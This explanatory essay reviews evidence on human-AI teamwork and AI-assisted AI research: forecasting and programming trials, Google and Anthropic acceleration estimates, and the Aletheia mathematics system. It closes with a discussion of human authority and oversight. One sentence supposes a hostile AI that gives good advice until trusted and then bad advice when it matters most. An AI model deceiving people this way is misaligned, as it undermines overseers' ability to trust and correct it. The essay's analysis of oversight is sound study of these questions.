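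A 2025 forecasting trial of 991 people by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that a language-model assistant made people's predictions roughly a quarter more accurate. The control group had a weaker model that offered no predictions. The trial therefore shows that AI can help forecasters, but it doesn't show that forecasters can improve on the AI's own predictions. Many of the studies that companies cite in favour of human-AI teamwork have the same limitation.

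METR's 2025 programming trial had no AI-only group either, but it did compare how much developers thought AI helped them with how much it actually did. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random half. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards thought it had saved 20%, but they actually took 19% longer with it. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date. The developers' mistake about their own speed is more worrying, because people who can't tell whether an AI is helping them will struggle to decide how much to rely on it.

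### How much of AI research still needs people

The tasks in these trials took minutes or hours. Evidence about longer work comes from AI companies, whose staff now use AI to build its successors. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant overall acceleration of the company's AI research and said that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

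The 88% figure is the share of changes that involved people, which can differ from the share of the work they did. Suppose 100 changes used to take a developer an hour each. If AI now makes 12 of them alone and the others still take an hour, the total falls to 88 hours and work goes 14% faster. If AI also halves the time people spend on the other 88, the total falls to 44 hours and work goes more than twice as fast. People would be involved in 88% of changes in both cases. The figure also counts a change the same way whether a developer redesigned it or only told the AI what to build.

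Seven weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal notes that he did not say the process could run without people (*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). His remark doesn't quite contradict the October report, since AI can contribute a lot to a project without speeding up the whole project. But the October report describes an assessment, while his remark comes from an interview in which the head of a company was explaining its success.

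METR's outside assessment of Anthropic found more acceleration. As Lorica (2026) summarises it in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

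These measurements all cover people and AI together. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested AI alone. They asked leading models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. This is a strict test, because researchers publish their successes, and most human projects would also fall short of those. A fairer test would give other researchers the same problem and budget, with and without AI.

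In mathematics, AI has produced results with much less help. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* describes Aletheia, a system that independently wrote a research paper and disproved a decade-old conjecture. Its developers also tried it on 700 open problems in December 2025. Of the 200 answers that experts could clearly assess, they judged 137 fundamentally wrong and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 answered the question the mathematicians had meant to ask. Aletheia found those 13 answers with little human help, but people did much of the work of identifying them.

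Models have become much better at mathematics since then. Computers can also now check very long proofs, as they did in November 2026 for the Riemann hypothesis. People no longer have to follow each step of such a proof, but they still have to confirm that it proves the statement they care about. Aletheia's other 50 correct answers failed on this point, and checking the steps would not have revealed it.

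People can specify success more easily for a mathematical proof than for a change to a large program, which has to fit plans and habits that nobody has fully written down. This probably explains much of the contrast between Google's 88% and Aletheia's paper. If so, people will remain useful longest in work whose aims are hard to state, even if AI is better at every step they can state.

### Skill and authority

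A person who adds no skill may still have authority over what the machine does. A patient can't improve a surgeon's technique but can refuse the operation. A correspondence player who copies every move from a program still decides whether to offer a draw. So the result of the meta-analysis, whether positive or negative, doesn't show whether people have kept control.

But when the machine is better, giving people the final decision can make results worse. In the experiment with hotel reviews, it lowered accuracy from 73% to 69%. A website that removed its human moderators would gain four percentage points, and its competitors would then have a reason to do the same. The loss from keeping people in charge is likely to grow as AI improves. Companies could avoid some of it by letting people set aims and limits while AI makes the individual decisions, but people would then have less chance of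 noticing that something had gone wrong. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data, mostly from tests of what AI can do, may not reveal the wider effects of automating AI research. Google's figure has this weakness, because it doesn't separate the changes that people understood and could have rejected from those they only approved.

The AI in these experiments was never trying to mislead people, yet they still had trouble spotting its mistakes. A hostile AI could give good advice until people trusted it and then give bad advice when it mattered most.

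Freestyle chess comes closest to a conflict, because centaurs (human-computer teams) played against programs that had no human partner. But the conflict was mild, because the opposing program couldn't tamper with the team's computers. The team could also run a program as good as its opponent's, so it could always match its opponent by copying its own program's moves. People facing an AI better than any on their side could not do this.

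Games with an hour or more per player also gave people time to think. If someone needs five seconds to approve each action, their system can take only 12 actions a minute, while one that needs no approval might take thousands. For this reason, network defenders already let software block most attacks automatically, and people review its actions later.
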